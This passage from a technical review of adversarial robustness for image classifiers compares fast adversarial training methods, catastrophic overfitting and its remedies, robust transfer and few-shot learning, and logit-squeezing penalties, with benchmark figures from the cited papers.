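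Starting from the unaltered image gave 0.00% robust accuracy, starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37%, and a random start gave 44.01%. With a random start, raising the step size α from 8/255 to 10/255 increased robust accuracy to 46.06%, with 83.81% clean accuracy, after 12 minutes of training. Raising α to 16/255 reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%, so the method works only within narrow limits.

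FGSM is a weak attack, so networks trained with it might only mask their gradients. *Fast is better than free* tested for this on MNIST, using networks small enough for a solver to compute their exact robustness. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The solver could not handle the CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence for their robustness comes only from attacks.

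On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours on four of the same GPUs. It reached 43.4% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. Free training with m = 4 took 52 hours (39 with faster arithmetic) and reached 43.3% and 31.1%. Its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher at the smaller budget and 5 points higher at the larger one. That gain could justify the longer training if most of the images will be harmless.

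### Counting the passes

*Fast is better than free* also measured the shortest schedule each method needs to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table compares these schedules with the original ones, timed on the same kind of GPU. A pass is one forward and one backward computation for every training image, and the epoch counts for free training include the repetitions.

| Schedule | Epochs | Passes per epoch | Total passes | Minutes |
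|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-step PGD, original | 205 | 8 | 1,640 | 4,966 |
| Free, m = 8, original | 205 | 1 | 205 | 674 |
| 7-step PGD, short | 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8, short | 80 | 1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single-step, short | 15 | 2 | 30 | 6.3 |

The number of passes falls by a factor of 55 from the first row to the last. Most of this reduction comes from shorter training schedules rather than changes to the attack. These schedules raise the learning rate steadily from zero to a high peak and then lower it back to zero, which lets the network learn in far fewer epochs. They alone cut 7-step PGD from 1,640 passes to 80, a factor of about 20. Replacing seven attack steps with one gives a further factor of 2.7.

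Training times fall even more because the short runs use a smaller network and half-precision arithmetic, which stores most numbers in 16 bits. Within the short runs, a pass takes about 13 seconds with every method, so training time is roughly proportional to the number of passes.

A target of 45% also favours the single-step method, which can't go much higher in this set-up. With 40 epochs, or 320 passes, 7-step PGD reached the 50.69% mentioned above in 69 minutes. For a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, more than four points of robust accuracy is worth an extra hour of training. Single-step training is more useful for large datasets, for trying out many designs, and for anyone who has to retrain often.

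### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* introduced the term catastrophic overfitting for the collapse that gave the 0.00% results above. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded it while training a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, roughly the network's clean accuracy. FGSM had stopped working as an attack, so the network was in effect training on harmless images. Someone who logs only the training loss and FGSM accuracy would see a sudden improvement.

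Unlike robust overfitting, the collapse is sudden, and it destroys PGD accuracy on the training images too.

The random start only raises the perturbation budget at which FGSM training fails. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training works up to a budget of about 6/255 and that the random start extends this to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy is zero again. On SVHN, training with the random start already fails at 6/255. Free training and 2-step PGD training also collapse, at higher budgets. The following results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping. The number of passes is calculated from the training schedules, except for GradAlign, where it is based on the measured slowdown.

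| Training | Passes | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 60 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 96 | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| 2-step PGD | 90 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | about 180 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| 10-step PGD | 330 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The 9.92% mean for 2-step PGD has a standard deviation of 14 points because only some of the runs collapsed. One good run at a large budget is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe from collapse at that budget.

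### Why one step stops being enough

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly the gradient stays the same within the budget, as FGSM requires, with a quantity that they call gradient alignment:

average of cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

Here η is random noise within the budget. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. After that, the gradient at the image was almost no help in predicting the gradient a few colour levels away, and a single long step could no longer find the adversarial examples.

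They also produced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In large networks, they could not find particular filters that caused the collapse. They proved that a wide one-layer network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, which helps explain why FGSM training always starts well.

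These results explain why the attack fails, but not why training moves the network into such a state. Keeping the gradients aligned prevents the collapse, which is the best evidence that lost alignment is a cause and not just a symptom.

It is less clear why the random start helps. *Fast is better than free* suggested that it gives the network more varied examples, including changes smaller than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation in training to the full ±ε in each colour value. The network was about as robust as before (50.64% compared with 50.48%), so this kind of variety isn't necessary.

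They argued instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. The expected ℓ2 length of the perturbation, with d colour values, is at most

√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With α = 1.25ε this comes to 0.89·ε·√d, as if every value moved by about 7 levels instead of 8. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the gradient is still accurate. Consistent with this, plain FGSM with a 7-level step and no randomness reached 45.35%, close to the random-start method's 45.60%, when both were stopped early. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the next remedy makes the perturbation longer and still prevents the collapse.

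### GradAlign and N-FGSM

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

GradAlign's penalty contains gradients, so updating the parameters requires differentiating through a gradient computation. This makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation budget tested, up to 32/255, although clean accuracy at 32/255 was only 23%.

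At 8/255, however, 2-step PGD is slightly more robust than GradAlign and needs half the passes, as the table above shows. GradAlign is worth considering only at perturbation budgets where a few PGD steps no longer suffice. The weight λ also needs tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255 for CIFAR-10, and 2.5 at 8/255 for SVHN.

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a remedy with no extra cost. Their method, N-FGSM, adds stronger noise than the budget allows and does not clip the result:

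x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with each entry of η between −k and k

N-FGSM's default noise size is k = 2ε, and its default step size is α = ε. In the earlier random-start method, the noise and the attack step together must stay within ε. If the noise is strong, clipping removes much of the step and leaves the perturbation closer to plain noise. N-FGSM instead treats the noise as part of the training image and adds the full attack step to it. A colour value can therefore change by up to 3ε during training, though the test attack must still stay within ε. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, the perturbation's typical ℓ2 length is about 1.5·ε·√d, or 1.7 times that of the random-start method.

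Both changes are necessary. A larger step without noise gave 0% robust accuracy. With noise of k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68%, and a step of 1.5ε caused a collapse. De Jorge and colleagues observed that the loss stays smooth around the images after N-FGSM training, much as it does after GradAlign, but they do not fully explain why noise has this effect.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, AutoAttack gave these results:

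| Budget | GradAlign clean | GradAlign robust | N-FGSM clean | N-FGSM robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.55% | 65.65% | 88.36% | 66.06% |
| 8/255 | 81.69% | 44.11% | 80.36% | 44.36% |
| 12/255 | 73.46% | 28.66% | 71.03% | 30.45% |
| 16/255 | 61.66% | 18.40% | 62.86% | 19.00% |

N-FGSM matches or slightly beats GradAlign on robust accuracy with a third of the computation, but it usually loses a point or two of clean accuracy. Under the PGD test used in the earlier table, it reaches 48.12% at 8/255 with 60 passes. That is about the same as 2-step PGD training, which takes 90 passes, and about two points below 10-step PGD training, which takes 330. The gap to 10-step PGD grows with the perturbation budget.

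The default noise and step size don't always work. With a larger WideResNet, De Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise to k = 4ε at a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and reduce the step to 8/255 at budgets of 10/255 and 12/255 on SVHN. GradAlign was even harder to tune for that network, and they found no competitive setting on SVHN at 6/255 or above. The budget at which plain FGSM training collapses also depends on the architecture. With VGG-16, an older convolutional network, training still worked at 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255.

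The two papers report conflicting ImageNet results at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the random-start method collapse to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM collapse to 0.08% while the random-start method kept 16.5% and N-FGSM reached 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say they did not have the resources to repeat their runs with different random seeds, so chance may account for some of the conflict. Neither group saw any collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM.

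### Research on the collapse in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies look for earlier signs of the collapse and for why training doesn't correct itself. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies "abnormal" adversarial examples, training images on which the attack step lowers the loss it is meant to raise. A few of these appear before the collapse. The thesis adds a penalty that discourages them and reports that this prevents the collapse with negligible extra computation.

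*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it used for more than one class. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. On this view, the FGSM perturbation acts as the pattern, and the network can identify the class from it. They propose repairing a collapsed network by fine-tuning it or reinitialising part of it, and preventing the collapse by penalising unusually large deviations in the weights. *SORA* (2026) surveys other remedies, which adapt the step size to each image or reuse perturbations from earlier in training.

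In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two of these snapshots, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust version of the network to a collapsed one, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the path, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Because the loss is nearly the same for both networks, minimising it does little to return training to the robust one.

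The robust version in this experiment was a moving average of the weights. Many trainers keep such an average as a second copy of the network, which moves a small fraction of the way towards the current weights after each update. Pan's copy moved 0.05% of the way each time and kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from a benchmark of fast methods, the average never collapsed in seven and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in the other four. Before testing the averaged network, the trainer has to recompute the training statistics stored in its batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, so that they match the averaged weights. Pan reports that the effect disappears without this step.

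Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images drops too far below its best value. The reset adds no computation, but it didn't fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. It worked with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Resets prevented the collapses that otherwise occurred in half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs, and it reached 50.45% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, which is 0.25 points above a multi-step reference, with about half the computation.

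If these numbers are right, fast training now nearly matches ordinary PGD training on small networks. They come from a single-author preprint that takes its baselines from the benchmark's published results instead of rerunning them. The 50.45% also can't be compared directly with the 44.36% for N-FGSM above, because the training set-ups differ.

Pan's measurements are useful for monitoring training. The FGSM and PGD directions begin to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. That is less than one epoch of CIFAR-10 at the usual batch size of 128, so a check after each epoch may give no warning. Weak test attacks are also misleading. Accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was defeating the network. Three steps of 2/255 each could change a colour value by at most 6 levels, less than the budget of 8.

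### Choosing a method and watching the run

The following procedure assumes a network trained from scratch. Its thresholds come mostly from small networks on CIFAR-10. Existing robust models and generated images can improve the results of any method here.

One pass is a single epoch of ordinary training. Timing one pass on the real network and hardware, then dividing the available time by the result, gives the number of passes the budget allows.

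**2. Choose the method by passes and ε.**

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Small images, 300 or more passes affordable | 7- or 10-step PGD for 30–40 epochs, at any ε |
| Small images, about 90 passes, ε up to 8/255 | 2-step PGD with α = ε/2, or N-FGSM for slightly lower clean accuracy and fewer passes |
| Small images, 60 passes or fewer | N-FGSM with k = 2ε and α = ε |
| Small images, ε above 8/255, too few passes for 7-step PGD | N-FGSM, with GradAlign as the fallback |
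| ImageNet, ε of 2/255 or 4/255 | N-FGSM or random-start FGSM for about 15 epochs |

Free training is missing from the table because, on CIFAR-10, 2-step PGD is more robust for about the same number of passes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training for its robust models. On ImageNet, free training remains an option when clean accuracy matters more than training time.

A useful check for collapse is to hold out 1,000 training images, attack them after every epoch, and log the result next to clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy. The attack should be PGD with at least 10 steps of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255. For CIFAR-10, this adds about 10% to the computation of single-step training. *Fast is better than free* used a lighter check, 5-step PGD on one batch of training images, but Pan's results with three steps are a reason to prefer the stronger attack. Attacking one batch of 128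 held-out images every 50 updates may show the collapse as it begins, and also adds about 10%.

Saving the version with the highest PGD accuracy on the held-out images and keeping a moving average of the weights both take little extra computation. These precautions are useful because a network that loses its robustness during training rarely regains it by itself.

**5. It is best to stop training at once if PGD accuracy falls sharply while FGSM accuracy rises.** With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a fall of ten points or more between two epochs is not noise. The averaged weights and the last good version are then worth testing. If the collapse came early, it is better to start again with stronger noise, a smaller step or one more PGD step than to keep the saved network. With plain FGSM, *Fast is better than free* recovered 38.86% robust accuracy by stopping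 early, but clean accuracy was 71.14%, some 14 points below that of the full run.

If PGD accuracy declines slowly rather than collapsing, the cause is robust overfitting, which the remedies for collapse won't prevent. Keeping the best saved version of the model avoids the loss. On a long schedule, N-FGSM peaked at 48.48% and ended at 36.56% without collapsing. That peak was only 0.36 points above the 48.12% from the 30-epoch schedule.

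If ε is near the point where the method is known to fail, the run should be repeated with at least three random seeds, and the results should include every run, even those that collapsed. The chosen network should also be tested with AutoAttack. For N-FGSM at 8/255, AutoAttack gives a robust accuracy almost four points lower than 50-step PGD does.

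## Training with few examples from a robust pretrained model

The fast methods of the previous section reduce computation, but they still need a full training set. Someone with thirty labelled pictures per class usually turns to transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on a large source dataset to a small target dataset. If the source network was trained without a defence, the adapted classifier can have good clean accuracy but has essentially no robustness. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier adapted from an adversarially trained network keeps part of that network's robustness, even without training on adversarial examples made from the target images. Their paper is also the second chapter of Ghiasi's thesis.

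### Freezing the feature layers

A deep classifier consists of feature layers, which turn an image x into a list of numbers z(x), and a last layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The transfer method keeps the feature layers and replaces the last layer:

1. Train a network adversarially on the source dataset, or download one.
2. Remove its last layer and freeze the parameters θ* of all the others.
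3. Add a new last layer with weights w for the target classes.
4. Train only w, on unaltered target images, to minimise L(z(x, θ*), y, w).

Robustness can carry over to a new linear classifier trained on the pretrained model's features. Suppose that no permitted change to an image moves its features by more than r in the ℓ2 norm. The gap between the scores of any two classes a and b then changes by at most ‖w_a − w_b‖ · r. If the gap on clean images is usually larger than that, most attacks fail. Adversarial training tends to make r small for the source images but doesn't guarantee this for new images, so only testing can show how robust the features are on them.

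Shafahi and colleagues found which part of a robust network made it robust by retraining progressively more of its layers. They divided a WideResNet into 17 blocks, reinitialised the last few, and trained only those blocks for 20,000 updates on clean images from the same dataset. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, with figures from Ghiasi's thesis.

| Blocks retrained, counting from the output | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
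|---|---|---|
| None | 45.84% | 22.76% |
| 1 | 46.06% | 24.61% |
| 2 | 46.43% | 24.72% |
| 3 | 44.56% | 20.61% |
| 4 | 36.54% | 15.57% |
| 6 | 22.28% | 8.28% |
| 8 | 14.08% | 5.14% |
| 11 | 6.02% | 2.28% |
| 17 | 0.00% | 0.01% |

Retraining the last block or two does no harm. If more blocks are retrained, they can form new features, and training on clean images doesn't prevent those features from relying on faint patterns that predict the class but are easy for an attacker to change. Retraining all 17 blocks produces an ordinary network.

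### From ImageNet to CIFAR

For a more realistic test, Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet with free training at a budget of 5/255. It had 59.05% clean accuracy and about 27% robust accuracy, measured throughout this test under 20-step PGD at 5/255. They enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels to fit this network and trained only a new last layer. For comparison, they also trained the same architecture from scratch with free training.

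| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from an ordinary ImageNet model | 90.49% | 0.01% | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| Transfer from the robust ImageNet model | 88.33% | 22.66% | 68.88% | 15.21% |
| Free training from scratch | 82.00% | 53.11% | 59.90% | 29.54% |

Robust transfer gives six to nine points more clean accuracy than free training from scratch, but only about half the robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps most of the source model's 27% robust accuracy. That comparison favours the CIFAR-10 classifier, because it chooses among only ten classes while the source model chooses among 1,000.

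When all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are available, transfer is a poor choice for robustness. Single-step training from scratch reached 46% robust accuracy at the larger budget of 8/255 after 12 minutes.

A side experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows how a test can overstate robustness. The new last layer could fit only 88.84% of the CIFAR-100 training images, so they tried adding more layers on top of the frozen features. One hidden layer was enough to fit every training image, but test accuracy did not improve. Accuracy under PGD seemed to rise with each added layer, even with an ordinary source model, where it went from 0.00% with no hidden layer to 6.61% with five. They suspected gradient masking and switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which uses the class scores directly. Accuracy then returned to 0.00%, while the classifier built on the robust source stayed robust under the same attack.

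### How many images per class

Transfer makes more sense when target images are scarce. Shafahi and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-100 with 5, 10, 15, 30, 60, 125 or 250 images per class. They compared the frozen-feature method with free training from scratch and with adversarial fine-tuning, which starts from the same robust ImageNet model but trains on target images attacked with 3-step PGD.

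With very few images per class, transfer had the highest clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning became the most robust method, but transfer still had the highest clean accuracy at every size. Free training from scratch did worse than adversarial fine-tuning on both measures. A repeat on CIFAR-10, which left out training from scratch, showed the same overall pattern.

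The ranking by robust accuracy changes somewhere between 5 and 250 images per class. Shafahi and colleagues present the results as bar charts and do not give the exact number, which would depend on the dataset and the source model.

They estimate that adversarial fine-tuning takes about three times as much compute as transfer because it uses three attack steps. The gap can be much wider in practice. Without random crops and flips, a trainer using transfer can compute each image's frozen features once and store them, whereas an attack has to run through the whole network every time. But both jobs are small. At 30 images per class, 50 epochs on CIFAR-100 process 150,000 images, the same number as three epochs on the full training set. A builder in the uncertain range can therefore run both methods and compare them under attack on held-out images.

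### Training every layer without forgetting

Freezing the features of a robust model limits clean accuracy. In a transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a robust source gave 72.05% clean accuracy, compared with 83.05% for an ordinary source. Training all the layers on clean images would close this gap but destroy the robustness. Shafahi and colleagues therefore adapted learning without forgetting, a method for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one. Their loss is

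minimise over w and θ: L(z(x, θ), y, w) + λ · ‖z(x, θ) − z(x, θ*)‖₂

The first term is the ordinary loss on the target images. The second is a penalty for moving the features away from those of the robust source model. The network starts as a copy of the source. Training updates only the last layer for the first 10,000 steps, then all the weights for another 10,000. These are the results for CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

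| Penalty weight λ | Robust | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 17.70% | 72.05% |
| 0.1 | 18.62% | 73.39% |
| 0.01 | 17.55% | 77.73% |
| 0.005 | 17.61% | 79.35% |
| 0.0025 | 15.42% | 81.90% |
| 0.001 | 4.70% | 86.15% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.61% | 89.07% |

At λ = 0.005, clean accuracy is seven points higher than with frozen features, and robust accuracy is practically the same. Reducing this weight to 0.001 removes most of the robustness, so λ needs to be tuned by measuring accuracy under attack.

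The penalty compares features only on unaltered images, so nothing in the loss stops an attack from changing an image's features. The network probably remains robust because it stays close to the robust network it started from. The method also does without data augmentation, because it relies on stored source features. Shafahi and colleagues found that these features differ too much from those of cropped or flipped copies to be used in their place.

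A more serious limit is that robust accuracy stays near what the frozen features provide, far below the 45.84% from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself. The method is also not especially quick. Its 20,000 updates on batches of 128 images amount to about 51 epochs of CIFAR-10, while N-FGSM trains from scratch in 60 epochs and reaches 48% accuracy under PGD. Learning without forgetting would be more attractive with a small target dataset, but the published experiments use full datasets, so its benefit on small ones is unproven.

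It can also slightly improve an existing robust model. With CIFAR-100 as both source and target and λ = 0.0001, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.38% and accuracy under PGD from 22.76% to 23.95%.

### Training the features for few-shot learning

Standard adversarial training takes no account of the later step in which someone fits a new last layer to a handful of images. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, made that step part of the training. They built on meta-learning, which trains a network on many small practice tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. Their version, adversarial querying, repeats four steps:

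1. Draw a small task of a few classes, with "support" images to learn from and separate "query" images to test on.
2. Fine-tune the network on the unaltered support images.
3. Attack the query images with PGD, using the fine-tuned network.
4. Update the original network to lower the loss on the attacked query images, taking gradients back through the fine-tuning step.

The objective is the usual one for adversarial training, except that the attacker faces the fine-tuned network:

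minimise over θ: 𝔼 [ max over δ of L(A(θ, S), x + δ, y) ]

A(θ, S) denotes the parameters after fine-tuning on the support set S. Only training the source model requires the attack steps. Adding a new class later takes a few clean images, which suits uses such as recognising faces from a few photographs.

Goldblum and colleagues compared this with robust transfer on Mini-ImageNet, a few-shot benchmark, using five images per new class. All three rows of the table use R2-D2, which freezes the features and fits the last layer by ridge regression, a linear method with an exact solution. The robust figures are for 20-step PGD attacks at 8/255.

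| Training of the feature layers | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-learning | 73.01% | 0.00% |
| Standard adversarial training, then transfer | 39.13% | 25.33% |
| Adversarial querying | 57.87% | 31.52% |

Adversarial querying was 19 percentage points more accurate than robust transfer on clean images and 6 points more accurate under attack. With only one image per class, its lead under attack fell to 3 points. ProtoNet, a method that assigns an image to the class with the nearest average features, was slightly more robust with transfer than with adversarial querying (18.06% against 17.69%), also with one image per class.

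Their other experiments support freezing the features here too. MAML normally fine-tunes every layer, but fine-tuning only the last layer raised its clean accuracy from 33.45% to 40.06% and its robust accuracy from 23.07% to 25.15%. Attacking the support images as well as the query images gave no improvement. Using ridge regression as the last layer was more robust than using a support vector machine, even on the same feature architecture.

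Training the source model by adversarial querying with n attack steps takes n + 1 times as many gradient steps as ordinary meta-learning. It also needs a large collection of labelled classes to draw practice tasks from, so only the new classes can have few examples.

### Starting from an ordinary model

Goldblum and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning added little robustness to an ordinary MAML model. With five images per class on Mini-ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 0.03% to 1.55%. Adding robustness during fine-tuning would be useful because ordinary pretrained models are much easier to find than robust ones.

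Later work with larger models also suggests that robustness depends on the pretrained model. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters, produces insufficiently robust models when it starts from an ordinary pretrained model. They concluded that a robust pretrained model is necessary. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, call the problem "suboptimal transfer" and propose reducing it by varying the perturbation budget on a schedule during fine-tuning. This may help someone without a robust pretrained model, but it requires attacking the target images throughout fine-tuning.

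### Prompts and adapters for image-text models

Many recent studies of learning from few examples use image-text models such as CLIP. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a sentence into a vector. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vector of a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class with the closest vector. In prompt learning, the trainer replaces the words around the class name with learned vectors and leaves both networks frozen. Adversarial prompt learning trains those vectors on adversarial examples.

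With so few parameters to train, a small number of images can be enough. But the computation per image hardly falls, because every attack step still runs through the whole image network. A text prompt changes only the text vectors that CLIP compares with the image's vector, much as a new last layer would, so it can't make the image's vector more stable under attack.

Changing the image vector itself requires adapting the image network, for instance with low-rank adapters. An adapter keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, training fits 6,144 parameters instead of 589,824. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines such adapters with adversarial training on few images.

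Reported gains among the prompt methods are modest. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained on 16 images per class and compared its method with FAP, an earlier form of adversarial prompt learning. The new method had higher robust accuracy on 10 of 11 datasets, by an average of 1.61%, and gained somewhat over 4% on classes left out of training. The choice of attack alone can produce differences of this size, so a 1.61% lead is a weak reason to choose one prompt method over another unless it also holds under AutoAttack.

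*TAME* (2026) tunes prompts at test time, when the image may already be an adversarial example. RobustBench excludes this kind of test-time optimisation, and the robust accuracy of such a method is unreliable unless the attack accounts for the tuning step.

The largest reported gain comes from changing the source model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model adversarially from scratch on web-scale data, whereas earlier work had lightly fine-tuned an existing one. They report about 20% higher robustness on ImageNet than the previous best models, and better recognition of classes for which the model had no training examples.

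### What the source model costs and what it resists

Transfer shifts most of the computation needed for robustness to whoever trains the source model. In the ImageNet-to-CIFAR experiments, this meant running free adversarial training on all of ImageNet. A small project could not adversarially train CLIP on web-scale data. Builders can avoid this computation if they can download a suitable model. Training a source model for a single small target saves no computation, though the source images may still make up for the shortage of target images.

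In the bachelor's thesis *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks*, Wünsch (2026) points out that the savings grow when one source model is used for several targets. Wünsch transferred robustness from MNIST to EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, and from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Transfer was roughly 10 to 250 times faster than adversarial training from scratch and kept about 66% of the robustness. Robustness here is the median size of the smallest change that fools the network, as found by a PGD-based search, so the 66% does not refer to robust accuracy.

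Robustness transfers better when the source and target are more similar. Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes and trained a robust source model on one set. With a new last layer, the model reached 25.16% robust accuracy on the same classes but only 15.86% on the others, although all the images came from the same dataset. They average the two results and find the mean close to the robust accuracy of a network trained adversarially on all 100 classes. This comparison makes transfer look better than it is, because choosing among 50 classes is easier than among 100.

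Transfer is riskier when the target images differ more from the source images. *CARTL* (2021) includes a transfer from CIFAR-10 to the house-number photographs of SVHN. It proposes making the frozen layers give similar features for clean and attacked images, which amounts to reducing r in the calculation above. For X-rays or satellite images, a builder should not assume that the source model's robustness carries over until they have attacked the finished classifier on target images.

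The new classifier also inherits the threat model its source was trained against. Training a last layer on clean images cannot add robustness that the features lack, so a source trained at 5/255 in the ℓ∞ norm gives no assurance at 8/255 or in the ℓ2 norm. If images are enlarged before classification, an attacker who can alter the enlarged image has far more values to change than one who can alter only the original, so the test should apply the attack at the point where a real attacker could.

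A public source model also helps attackers, because they can download the same feature layers. Only the last layer is then unknown to them, so keeping the finished classifier secret protects it very little.

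## Penalties that replace or support adversarial examples

A trainer can also add a penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with some unwanted property of the network, such as large weights. Some researchers have proposed penalties as replacements for adversarial examples, which would avoid the computation of the attack steps. The one that needs the least computation, a penalty on the size of the class scores, mostly hid adversarial examples from weak attacks. A penalty on the input gradient has done much better in tests but saves less computation. Researchers have also combined other penalties with the attack steps to try to get more robustness from the same training run.

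### The score gap and the gradient gap

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, started from what adversarial training does to the class scores, which researchers also call logits. Suppose the scores change linearly near an image. Let z_y be the score of the correct class and z_k that of a competing class. As with a linear classifier, an ℓ∞ attacker can then narrow the gap by ε times the summed absolute differences between the two gradients. The label flips once the gap closes, at a perturbation of size

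ε_L = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₁

With a score gap of 2 and a gradient difference of 100, ε_L is 0.02, or about 5 levels on the 0–255 scale. The formula works well at small budgets. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted 54.97% accuracy at 8/255, and the network kept 56.22% under FGSM. But at MNIST's much larger budget of 0.3, it predicted 56.73% accuracy for a network that kept 95.25%.

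Adversarial training raises ε_L even though it narrows the score gap, because it shrinks the gradient difference far more. Shafahi and colleagues therefore asked whether a penalty that shrinks the scores would shrink the gradients too. Such a penalty doesn't necessarily raise ε_L, since halving every score halves both the score gap and the gradient difference, leaving their ratio unchanged.

### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

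Label smoothing makes the training labels less certain. An ordinary label y assigns 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. With N classes, the smoothed label is

y_smooth = (1 − α)·y + α/N

With α = 0.95 and ten classes, the correct class has a target probability of 0.145 and each of the others has 0.095. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the correct class's score exceeds the others by ln(0.145/0.095), or about 0.42, whereas with ordinary labels a wider gap always lowers the loss.

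Logit squeezing keeps the ordinary labels and penalises large scores directly:

minimise over θ: L(θ, x, y) + β·‖z(x)‖

Here ‖z(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores over the batch. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced this penalty.

Neither penalty works alone. On MNIST, networks trained with just one had 0.00% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Training on images with added Gaussian noise alone gave 11–12%, and combining noise with either penalty gave about 79%, compared with 93.20% for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues argue that noise extends the penalty's effect to the area around each training image, where adversarial examples lie.

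On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combination seemed to beat adversarial training. The noise in these runs had a standard deviation of 20 levels.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | 20-step PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, β = 10 | 92.68% | 76.37% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.95 | 92.88% | 75.25% | 43.00% | 41.29% |
| 7-step PGD training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

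Squeezing took 160,000 updates of one pass each. PGD training took 80,000 updates of eight passes, or four times the computation.

### How logit squeezing fared under stronger attacks

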